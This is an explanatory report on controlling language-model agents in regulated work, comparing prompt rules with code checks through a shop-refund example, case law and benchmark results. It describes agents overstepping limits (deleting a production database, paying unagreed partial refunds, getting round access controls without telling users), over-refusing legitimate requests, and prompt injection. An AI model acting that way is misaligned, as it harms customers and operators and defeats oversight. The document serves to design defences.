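# Controls for language model agents in regulated work: prompts and workflow architecture

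## What a language model agent is and where its controls can sit

A language model agent is software in which a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, carries out a task by calling other software. With only a chat window, the model can only write, but once a company connects it to an order database and a payment service, it can look up a purchase and send money back. Companies and public bodies now use agents to pay refunds, draft court filings, renew prescriptions and sort compliance alerts. Each job has a policy, the rules the organisation requires the agent to follow, and breaking a rule can hurt someone or violate the law. A control is anything the organisation adds to keep the agent within its policy, from a one-sentence instruction to a supervisor's signature.

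### The loop

*Building effective agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes most agents as models using tools in a loop. For example, an online shop might run a support agent with two tools, one that finds an order by its number and one that pays a refund. The shop's policy has four rules. The agent must look up the order before paying. It must never refund more than the customer paid. A claim of damage needs a photograph on file. Any refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval.

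A customer writes that a $620 espresso machine arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The shop's software assembles a text for the model. It opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop wrote, which hold the policy and a description of the two tools. The conversation so far comes after it.
2. The model produces its output. This is either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here it is an order lookup with the customer's order number.
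3. The shop's software carries out the call. It queries the database and adds the result to the conversation: one espresso machine, $620, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The model receives the whole text again, now a little longer, and produces its next output. It may ask for a photograph, or it may request a refund of $620.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes a closing reply or the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

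A draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes much the same arrangement, in which software fetches tools and data for the model several times during one task.

The third step matters most for control. The model produces a request, and money moves only when the shop's software acts on it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) makes the general point that an agent's reasoning takes external effect only through its tool calls, although a reply can also do damage if it promises money that the shop does not owe. Before the software acts on a request, another program or a person can review and refuse it. The order lookup hardly needs that scrutiny, but the refund does because it is a consequential action, meaning a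 tool call that moves money, changes a record, sends something out or otherwise affects the outside world.

### Six places for a control

The $620 refund passes six points at which the shop can act.

First, the shop can write "refunds above $500 need a supervisor" into the system prompt, but this rule works only if the model follows it. Second, the shop can require an order record and a stored photograph before any payment, so that a second person can check the basis for the refund. Third, it can limit the action itself, either by having the payment tool reject any amount above the price on the order or by not giving the agent that tool.

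Software can also control the order of steps. It can reject a refund if no lookup has been done, or it can run the lookup automatically instead of leaving that choice to the model. Because $620 is above $500, this case also reaches an approval checkpoint, where the system stops and shows the request to a supervisor, who must approve it before any money moves.

The sixth place where a control can sit is the pause while a case waits for a person. If the supervisor has gone home, the software has to save the order number, the photograph, the amount and whatever the agent has already told the customer, so that someone else can pick up the case in the morning without asking for the photograph again or paying twice. A transfer that meets this standard is called a resumable handoff.

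### Soft and hard controls

A soft control depends on a model's judgement, so it can fail on any run. A hard control is ordinary code outside the model, which gives the same result for the same inputs. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the same terms to classify ways of enforcing a policy. A rule in the prompt is always soft. A guard is a separate program or model that checks a proposed tool call before the software carries it out. It is hard if it consists of code and soft if it is a second model. When a control requires human approval, code can make the agent stop every time, but what follows depends on a person, who may be tired or in a hurry.

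Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a problem similar to the shop's in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They sell an access-control product for agents, and they used simulated tools. In the test, a business customer wants a refund after a service outage. The company's policy requires the agent to open a ticket, offer an extension, then offer a credit, and pay a refund only if the customer declines both offers. Six models each made five runs. The agents paid too early in 9 of 30 runs when they could read the policy but nothing enforced it, and in none when code enforced the order of steps.

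The zero is close to guaranteed, because the code rejects early refunds. The nine and what happened after a refusal are more informative. The guard blocked a refund in eight runs, and in six of those the agent went back, did the missing steps and finished properly. Complete success rose from 20 runs to 27. Thirty runs is a small sample, but the results suggest that a refusal need not end the case.

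How well soft controls work also depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues gave agents written procedures from seven customer-service settings, such as banks and libraries, and measured how often the system stopped requests that the procedure forbade. With the procedure in the prompt, the figure was 94% on one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 45% on a smaller model in the same family. With code checks, it was 98% on both. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports a similar spread for rules in the system prompt, with overall compliance ranging from 43.5% to 89.5% depending only on the model.

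Models improve within months, and most published measurements of these controls come from models older than the strongest available in December 2026. The best models Stettler and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is older still. A failure rate from such a test is good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but weak evidence of how often it happens with a current model. *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026) used the newer Claude Sonnet 5. Without the policy in its prompt, that model carried out forbidden calls in more than 98% of the episodes that tested for them. With the policy, it still did so in 13% to 15%. The policy prevented most of the forbidden calls, but the remaining rate is far too high for payments. Results for code checks should age more slowly, because the result of checking a given call does not depend on which model proposed it.

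A hard control enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If somebody at the shop types $5,000 instead of the policy's $500 limit, the code will let a $4,900 refund through without sending it to a supervisor. If they type $50, it will send nearly every routine refund to the supervisor's queue.

Incomplete rules are harder to spot than typing errors. In another of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, a customer asks for a $1,200 refund, the agent's ceiling is $500, and the correct response is to pay nothing and escalate. No payment exceeded the ceiling in any of the 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid a partial refund of $500 that the customer had never agreed to. The code allowed these payments because it only blocked amounts above $500. Stettler and colleagues note that preventing them would take a further rule, such as requiring a recorded acceptance from the customer or an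 authorisation from a manager.

### Who chooses the next step

The shop could also give the model much less to decide. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. These are best seen as two ends of a scale, and the shop's refund process could sit anywhere along it.

At the workflow end, software looks up the order, compares the amount with the price, and sends anything above $500 to a supervisor. The model only sorts the incoming message and words the reply. At the agent end, the model has both tools and decides when to use each.

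Salesforce, which sells software for building agents, describes a middle position in its design guide. In the guide's example of a bank transfer, the model handles the conversation, but the software keeps the transfer tool off the model's list until code has checked the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit, so the model cannot call it before then. Salesforce also warns that the model must never set the variable that opens the gate, and this applies to gates of every kind. If the shop's payment tool unlocks when the model reports that it has seen a photograph, the control is soft even though the lock is code.

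Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It warns that autonomy brings higher costs and compounding errors. A refund combines an unpredictable conversation with a predictable payment at the end, which is an argument for using a fixed workflow for the payment and leaving the conversation to the model.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which is how freely it chooses its steps, from its action-space, which is how much it can do. A rigid workflow with access to payments can lose the shop money if one of its steps is wrong, while an agent with only the lookup tool cannot, even if it has complete freedom. The framework also describes levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one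 who only observes. The shop's $500 rule belongs to a level in between, where the agent operates alone and needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount.

### Honest mistakes and hostile text

Refunds go wrong in two ways. Often nobody intends harm. The customer has a real complaint and the agent's output is aimed at resolving it, but a required step is missed. The nine early refunds in the outage test were of this kind.

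Such lapses are easy to miss because the final result can look fine. Xiao and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma, Barke and Zorn of Claude's runs on a customer-service benchmark, which found that 83% of the runs with full marks for outcome had broken a procedural rule. That figure may overstate the problem, since some procedural rules are minor. In Xiao and colleagues' own count on the same kind of test, 97% to 99% of the successful runs by Claude 3.7, an early 2025 model, broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A shop could tolerate that, but not missing approvals at the same rate.

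Someone may also write text to mislead the agent, which is called prompt injection. The system prompt, the customer's messages and any documents all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its operator's instructions from text that imitates them. The misleading text may come directly from the person in the chat, or it may be in an email, web page or attached receipt that the agent opens during legitimate work. In the second case, the customer and the shop may both be victims.

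A control can handle one of these problems and do little about the other. For example, a rule against issuing a refund before a lookup catches a skipped lookup, whatever caused it, but does nothing about an injected instruction that keeps the steps in order and changes where the money goes.

Xiao and colleagues ran code checks designed to catch injection on recorded attacks against 22 models, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The checks relied on the benchmark's own reference answers to identify legitimate recipients, whereas a real firm would have to identify them itself. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call; some, for example, only corrupted its written answer. In the rest, each value in the call was legitimate on its own, so the checks had nothing to flag.

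### What regulated work adds

In regulated work, the right customers must get the right refunds, and somebody must also be able to show an auditor, a court or the customer, perhaps months later, what the system did, on what basis and by whose authority. According to Salesforce's guide, "the agent decided" is no defence in a compliance review. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards does not help much, since the explanation is only more text from the model.

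A usable answer has to come from records that software writes while the case is in progress. For the espresso machine, these would include the order data returned by the lookup, the photograph, the version of the policy in force that day, the result of each code check, the approval and the payment. The exact list depends on the sector and its laws.

IMDA considers an agent's action unauthorised if the agent proceeds without an escalation that company procedure requires. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, to link that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department where accountability calls for it, and to record every delegation of authority. Users should not be able to grant an agent more power than they have. IMDA published its *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, four months after the first version.

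The technical methods are less settled than the advice. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof and how to link each action to a human authorisation. In the shop's case, the second would require a record that the supervisor approved $620 on this particular order with the photograph in view, not just that somebody pressed "accept" that morning.

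## Turning legal duties and company policy into rules, and choosing a control for each

A company has to know what a rule is before it can decide whether the rule belongs in the prompt or in code. Rules come from company policy, statutes, professional codes and court decisions, and nearly all of them are written for people. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, noted in a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A new clerk who reads "refund damaged goods promptly" fills in many details that the sentence leaves out. For an agent, someone has to spell out those details and then choose a control to enforce them.

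### What the law asks in four fields

In customer support, a company can be liable for what its agent tells people. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the claim.

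Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Business Law Today cautions that the ruling did not come from a court. But the reasoning rests on ordinary negligence law, so a court elsewhere would not need a new doctrine to reach the same result.

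Two details of the case matter when designing controls. The harm came from the chatbot's reply, so a limit on payments would not have prevented it. Also, Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, while Air Canada produced neither the contract terms it relied on nor evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal held both omissions against the airline.

Lawyers cannot pass their duty to check court filings to software. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the profession's model rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must review and correct the tool's output, including its citations and analysis, before submitting anything to a court. For other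 work, the amount of checking can vary with the tool and the task. Lawyers also need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. The opinion is advisory, but courts have punished breaches of Rule 11 over filings that cited invented cases.

US healthcare law restricts who may see patient information and who may make decisions about care. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires reasonable efforts to limit most uses and disclosures of patient data to the minimum necessary, but it exempts disclosures to providers for treatment. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software that health plans and insurers use to review requests for care may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the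 clinical issue, may determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

In financial compliance, FINRA's rules apply to agents as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If that system includes a model that sorts alerts, the firm's procedures may need to address the model's reliability. The risks listed in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) include agents that exceed the user's actual or intended authority and multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace afterwards. At that stage, FINRA mostly gave firms questions to consider, such as where to put a human in the loop.

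FINRA was more specific a year later. Its 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). These are suggestions, so a firm does not break a FINRA rule just by letting an agent move money, but it would probably have to explain the choice to an examiner.

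The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors, but its duties on logs and human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must record events automatically, and organisations that use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the design must let those people disregard the system's output or stop the system.

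These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that assesses people's credit for loans would normally be high-risk, while one that handles refunds for espresso machines would not.

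A high-risk system already in use before the duties' start date for that type of system is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Firms that replace the model behind an agent every few months will need to decide what counts as a significant change. The law firm COBALT notes in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the delay does not cover the act's transparency duties. These have applied since 2 August 2026 and include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

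### Four kinds of rule

Software cannot enforce any of these duties as written. Baracaldo leaves laws such as HIPAA out of her working definition of policy because somebody must first break them down into requirements that a machine can enforce. One way to do that is to ask, for each requirement, where software would find the information that shows whether it has been met.

Code can enforce some rules by checking only the tool call, comparing its arguments (inputs such as an amount or a recipient) with a fixed list or limit. For a hospital's billing agent, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard could become a list of data fields the agent may request, which would include charges and insurance details but not clinical notes. It is better still if the tool has no argument that could be used to break the rule. If a refund tool takes no account number and can only pay the original card, the model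 can't send the money to another account, either by mistake or because of misleading input.

Other rules depend on records. To comply with SB 1120, code can block a denial letter unless the case file contains a licensed clinician's decision. This works only if the agent cannot write to the field that holds the decision.

A rule can also depend on what somebody said in the conversation, such as whether a client consented or a customer agreed to a partial refund. Code may be unable to check such a rule, even a precise one, because the fact is in free text. A second model can read the transcript and judge whether the person agreed, which is a soft control. Alternatively, the customer can click a button to accept $500, and software can save the click as a record that code can check. This adds a step for the customer and does not work well on the telephone.

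Finally, some rules depend on judgement. A database lookup can't settle whether treatment is medically necessary or a series of trades looks suspicious. A model or a person has to decide, but code can still control which of them does. For example, an insurer can give its agent a tool for referring cases to a clinician but no tool for denying them.

Most duties break down into rules of several kinds. For example, take the duty to verify a court filing:

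- The filing tool accepts only the court and case number assigned to this matter, which code can check from the arguments.
- Every cited case exists in a legal database and contains the words quoted from it. Code can check this against records.
- The client has confirmed the facts in the draft. If that happened by email or in a chat, it depends on the conversation until somebody records it.
- Each case supports the point for which the draft cites it. This takes judgement, and under Rule 11 the lawyer who signs answers for it.

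A firm that automated only the citation check would catch invented cases and miss real ones that the draft misreads.

### How precise, how firm and where

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, proposed her framework in September 2026 after surveying what different groups of engineers mean by "policy". She compares policies on three dimensions. The first is how precise the policy's definition is, from strict ("remove social security numbers") to fuzzy ("prevent hateful speech"). The second is how firmly the chosen mechanism enforces the policy, from soft to hard. The third is where in the system enforcement happens, such as inside the model, at the tool call or in the agent's stored memory.

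Hard enforcement is a good match for a strict policy, while soft enforcement is acceptable for a fuzzy one because nothing better exists. For example, code cannot ban sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, because it has no exact definition. Baracaldo also describes a middle region, in which software splits a task into small steps, checks the model's output at each one and repeats any step that fails.

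She objects to enforcing a strict rule only by asking the model to follow it when a hard control is available. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In her example, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary database permissions could have stopped it.

She argues in part that models make errors even when nobody attacks them. She cites a study by Jha and colleagues in which agents met simulated faults, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs the agent then did something dangerous, such as getting round access controls, and in more than half of these cases it never told the user. In another study she cites, an attack called FragFuse defeated four agents whose access rules were only in the prompt, and it also got past three guards that relied on language models. A second model therefore cannot replace a code check for a rule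 that code can express.

She also worries about false confidence. People can write any rule into a prompt, so a prompt can give the impression that the company has a control for everything. She does not object to describing rules in a prompt to help the model plan, as long as nobody counts the description as enforcement.

Baracaldo argues from principle and from other people's experiments, and ran no comparison of her own. Her argument also depends on what "available" means. With enough forms, database fields and staff, a company could enforce almost any rule with a hard control, but few would do so for a rule about greeting customers by name. A prompt rule may be enough when a breach does little harm and is easy to correct. Her argument is much stronger for payments, filings and denials of care.

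Her framework also leaves a practical gap that the four kinds of rule help to fill. Code cannot enforce even a very strict policy, such as "Pay only if the customer has declined a replacement", until somebody has recorded the customer's answer.

To enforce policies, Baracaldo recommends a long-standing design from computer security in which one component intercepts each request, a second decides whether to allow it, and the policies are stored separately. A shop with this design can lower its approval limit from $500 to $400 without changing the agent. Every request must pass through the intercepting component. If the shop puts its check in the chat software and later connects a second agent directly to the payment tool, the second agent's refunds will go through unchecked.

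### Sorting a refund policy

The online shop's policy had four rules. Suppose the shop adds two more: customers must turn down a replacement before they can get a refund, and the shop gives refunds more than 30 days after delivery only in cases of genuine hardship.

| Clause | What settles it | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Look up the order before paying | Records | The payment tool fetches the order itself |
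| 2. Never refund more than the customer paid | Records | Code compares the refund, plus any earlier ones, with the payment |
| 3. A damage claim needs a photograph on file | Records for the file, judgement for what it shows | Code checks that the file exists; a model or a person looks at it |
| 4. Refunds above $500 need a supervisor | The call's arguments | Code holds the payment until a supervisor approves it |
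| 5. The customer must first turn down a replacement | The conversation | The customer chooses on a form; code checks the saved choice |
| 6. After 30 days, refund only for genuine hardship | Records for the date, judgement for the hardship | Code blocks late refunds until a named employee records an exception |

Clause 1 is meant to stop the agent from paying based only on what the customer says. The simplest way to enforce it is to have the payment tool read the order directly. Clause 2 needs the same data, so one piece of code can handle both clauses.

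Clause 2 leaves the programmer to define "paid". If the customer used a $50 voucher on the $620 espresso machine, the shop has to decide whether the limit is $620 or $570. The code must also subtract earlier refunds, or it will let the agent pay back the full price twice.

To enforce clause 4, the code has to add up all refunds on the order and compare the total with $500. If it checked each call separately, an agent could refund $620 by making two refunds of $310. The check therefore needs the order's refund records as well as the call's arguments.

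The right control for a clause can vary with the amount at stake. For clause 3, code can confirm that the customer uploaded an image for this order, but not what the image shows. Clause 4 covers the expensive cases, because the supervisor who reviews the $620 refund will see the image anyway. For a $15 mug, the shop could let a model judge the image and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

Clause 5 is strict, but whether it is met depends on what the customer says in the chat. A form that offers "replacement" and "refund" would record the customer's choice, and the agent must not be able to fill it in. For telephone calls, the shop may have to settle for a model that reads the transcript, with staff checking a sample.

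Clause 6 leaves late refunds to an employee's judgment. The prompt can list what the agent should ask the customer and pass on to the employee, while code blocks any late refund without a recorded exception. Every late request takes up an employee's time. If there are many, the shop might do better to change the policy, for example by allowing 60 days on orders under $50, a rule code can check alone.

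All six clauses also belong in the prompt. Without them, the agent will promise refunds that the code later blocks, and *Moffatt* shows that a wrong statement can cost a company money even if the agent issues no payment.

### Vague rules and who approves the translation

Some rules are vague on purpose. "Genuine hardship", like "reasonable care" in negligence law, leaves room for cases that nobody foresaw. The shop could replace it with a list, such as illness, job loss and bereavement, and have code check for a supporting document. Customers would get more consistent treatment, but one whose house had flooded would not qualify. The policy's owner, rather than the programmer, should decide whether the added consistency justifies excluding such cases.

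Strict rules need exceptions. Baracaldo gives the example of a hospital that lets only a patient's primary physician open the chart. A patient who arrives unconscious in the emergency room could die because the doctor there can't read it. Hospitals therefore have "break-the-glass" policies, which let the emergency doctor override the rule in defined circumstances. A company can build similar overrides for an agent's rules, but only a person should be able to use them.

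Two sensible rules may also conflict. In another of Baracaldo's examples, one policy forbids an agent to send email, and another requires it to message an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. Conventional access-control systems settle such conflicts with a written order of precedence. Refusals often override permissions, which here would block the message. Some toolkits for language models instead apply whichever policy is worded most like the user's request. Baracaldo criticises this because it leaves even the choice of rule to chance.

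Legal texts raise the same difficulties with more at stake. SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care for lack of medical necessity, and reserves the determination of necessity to clinicians. Approving a request may also be a determination of medical necessity, so an agent that approves requests automatically may break the law even if it never denies one. If software sends a case to a clinician's queue and it waits there for a week, the wait may count as a delay. A programmer who writes the code without asking about these two questions decides them anyway, perhaps without realizing that they are legal ones. The same happens when a model drafts the code from policy text.

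Somebody with authority over the policy, usually a lawyer, a compliance officer or the manager responsible for refunds, therefore has to approve its translation into code. Many of these people do not read code, but they can decide individual cases. The shop's team could give its manager a dozen difficult cases, such as a refund of exactly $500, a payment made partly by voucher, a photograph of the wrong machine, and a parcel left with a neighbour on the day the 30 days began. The manager decides each case before seeing the code's result. If the two differ, either the code has a bug or the policy can be read in two ways. In the second case, the manager chooses a reading and the team writes it down.

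The approved version of the rules needs a date and a number, so that the records of each case can refer to it. It should also identify the legal text behind each rule. When the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026 moved by sixteen months, a team that had built that date into its plans had to find every rule that depended on it.

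## Putting the rules in the prompt: what it achieves and where it fails

All six of the shop's refund clauses belong in the agent's prompt, including those that code enforces. For rules about tone or judgement, the prompt may be the only practical place. A company can rely on a prompt rule only as far as the model follows it, which varies with the difficulty of the request, the number of rules and what happens to the rules in a long session.

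### The same agent with and without the policy

The clearest comparison comes from *AgentPolicyForge*, a paper from Amazon's AWS AI Labs. Its test set, PolicyGym, is built from 254 simulated business settings, each with its own database and tools. Another 698 settings supplied training data. The ten types of rules cap amounts, forbid operations at certain hours, limit backdating, restrict users to their own records, put certain tables and identifiers off limits, limit where data may be stored, prevent changes to certain fields and flags, and require approval above a threshold.

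The team built each violating case in four steps:

1. Software picks a rule and a tool call that would break it, such as a transfer above a $500 limit.
2. A language model writes a user's request that leads towards that call.
3. Claude Sonnet 5, which has not seen the policy, responds with tool calls, and software runs them on a fresh copy of the database.
4. Rule-checking code and a language model each judge the calls, and a person reviews the model's verdict. The team discards cases that fail the review.

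An equal number of cases start from a compliant call. In every violating case, the agent was allowed to use the tool and only the amount, the record or the circumstances were wrong, so a list of permitted tools would have caught none of the violations.

Each cell in the table gives two figures. The first is for settings that resemble those used in training, and the second is for settings from groups left out of the training data.

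| Set-up | Violating requests carried out | Legitimate requests refused or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy, plus a trained guard | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The first row is close to 100% because the team kept a violating case only if an agent without the policy had made a violating call. In the second row, adding a few paragraphs of policy text to the prompt removed about 85% of the violations, but the agent also refused roughly one legitimate request in eleven.

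The guard in the third row is a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which the team trained for ten rounds on new examples that included its own earlier mistakes. It did better than the prompt on both measures. But the agent whose calls it checked had never seen the policy, so the test does not show how much a prompt and a guard would stop together. The guard could also flag a call for verification without blocking it. When the team counted every flag as a block, violations fell to about 3%, but the guard stopped 12.5% of legitimate requests in the familiar settings and 17.8% in the others.

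These figures are not rates for ordinary traffic, because the team wrote the violating requests to elicit violations. Suppose the policy forbids 1% of the requests the shop receives. Out of 10,000 requests, an agent with the policy in its prompt would carry out about 15 of the 100 forbidden ones and refuse about 870 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, and the shop would probably hear about the refusals first. This is only an illustration, since the team also wrote the legitimate requests around the rules, and everyday requests may be easier.

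*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on simulated calls to an airline's service desk, which are closer to everyday work. A language model checked each run for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to attempts to get round the policy. The group's results page, *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* (Princeton), shows that the three agents with the best safety scores had no violation in 97% to 99% of cases. That is much better than 85%, but at 98% compliance a shop with 5,000 refund conversations a week would still have 100 conversations with a violation. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

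PolicyGym includes only test cases that its own rule-checking code could decide, so a company could enforce nearly all of its rules with code if it had the necessary data before the call. The test therefore measures how well prompts enforce rules that a hard control should usually enforce. It provides little evidence about tone or hardship, where no hard control could replace the prompt. PolicyGym also does not compare its guard with a complete set of code checks.

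### How a good score becomes a poor one

An agent that handles a case correctly in a test may fail on the same case the next day. The usual way to measure this inconsistency comes from a series of customer-service tests by the AI company Sierra. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the second version, has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. One language model plays a customer with a problem, and another is the agent, which has a written policy and a set of tools. In the telecom tasks the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

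*PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into those in which the agent must refuse and those in which it must make the right change. Software compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and some tasks have further conditions, such as what the agent must tell the customer. Xiao and colleagues counted successful runs that broke procedural rules, so a pass does not prove that the agent followed the procedure.

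Barres and colleagues ran every task four times and reported pass^k, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all k trials. If the agent solves task i with probability p_i, then pass^k is the average of p_i^k over all tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose the shop tests three agents on 100 typical refund cases, and each scores 80% on a single trial:

| Agent | Chance of success on each case | pass^1 | pass^4 |
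| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% on 80 cases, 0% on 20 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100% on 50 cases, 60% on 50 | 80% | 56% |
| C | 80% on every case | 80% | 41% |

The figure for agent C is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, which is the chance that four customers with the same problem all get the right result. Agent A fails just as often overall, but the shop can find its 20 bad cases and send them to a person. The shop can't do that with agent C, because any case may go wrong.

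Real agents fall between A and C. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, reports that the pass rate fell from 72% on one trial to 60% on all five. If every task had been equally likely to fail, the second figure would have been about 20%. Many tasks still have mixed results, however. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs on each of 200 τ²-bench tasks that had passed a preliminary screen. Depending on the model, between 94 and 123 of these tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

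Setting the model to its least random mode does not remove this inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues used that mode wherever a model allowed it and still found low consistency, which they attribute to effects such as rounding differences that vary with server load. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if half succeed. On Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that solved 83% of tasks averaged 0.77. An agent would get that score if one run in five differed from the others on a little over a third of its tasks and all five runs agreed on the rest. The same models also varied considerably in how well they handled harmless rewording of a request.

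Flaws in the tests themselves cause some of the agents' failures. When Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand, they found that the simulated customer had made an error that prevented success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

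Policies that run to hundreds of pages are harder still. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a bank's support desk with 698 documents, which the agent has to search for products, procedures and even the names of its tools. A typical task drew on about 19 documents and took nine or ten tool calls. The best result was 25.5% on a single trial, and no set-up exceeded 13.4% over four trials. Even with the documents needed for each task placed directly in the prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the tasks, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty.

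### Why the rules fail

Because an agent's output varies between runs, it can get the same case right one day and wrong the next. Other conditions make failure more likely on every run.

Rules in a prompt can fail because there are too many of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as a word count, a required first word and lists of words to use or avoid. Code checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, it never obeyed them all, and the other four models did so in at most 2% of essays.

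Part of that fall comes from having more rules to break, since a model that followed each rule 99% of the time, independently, would obey all 40 in only 67% of essays. But Sonnet 5 also followed each rule less reliably. Its 24% corresponds to about 96.5% per rule, compared with more than 99% when there were 10 rules. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a re-scoring of 2025 data, in which 24 model configurations followed 92% to 100% of their instructions when there were 10 and 7% to 69% when there were 500.

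However, a shop with 80 clauses should not expect total failure, because all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay, while a typical refund involves only a few clauses. The results are a good reason to leave rules that are irrelevant to the case out of the prompt, but they don't reliably predict how often a particular refund rule will fail.

A customer's request can also conflict with the policy. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's system prompt over the user's messages, but models do not follow this order reliably. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites experiments in which models responded more to signs of authority or expertise than to the formal order. A customer who claims to be the regional manager may therefore get the model to break the policy.

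A competing request is more likely to make an agent break a rule when it is hard to recognise as forbidden. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models one rule at a time, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do exactly what the rule prohibited. With the rule in view, the models followed it in all 189 episodes. Without any rule, they did the forbidden thing in 47% of episodes. In PolicyGym, the agent has to work out whether an ordinary-looking amount, date or record breaks one of several clauses, and there the policy failed in 13% to 15% of cases. For the shop, a request for a refund without a photograph is fairly easy to recognise as forbidden, but a third partial refund that takes the order's refund total past $500 is harder.

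The evidence on long conversations is mixed. In Barres and colleagues' telecom tests, the two models they examined most closely, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. But longer tasks offer more chances to make a mistake, so this does not prove that the models lost track of the policy. Chen cites work by Gamage (2026) in which prohibitions had less effect as the conversation grew.

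Other results suggest that ordinary support chats are too short for length alone to matter much. Eliav tested how well the five models could find facts in documents of increasing size. All five were nearly perfect up to about 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments). At the largest size, 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 found between 67% and 87% of the facts, depending on how Eliav formatted the document. Few refund conversations approach 64,000 tokens, but an agent that works through a court file or a month of compliance alerts could exceed that.

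### Rules that disappear from the summary

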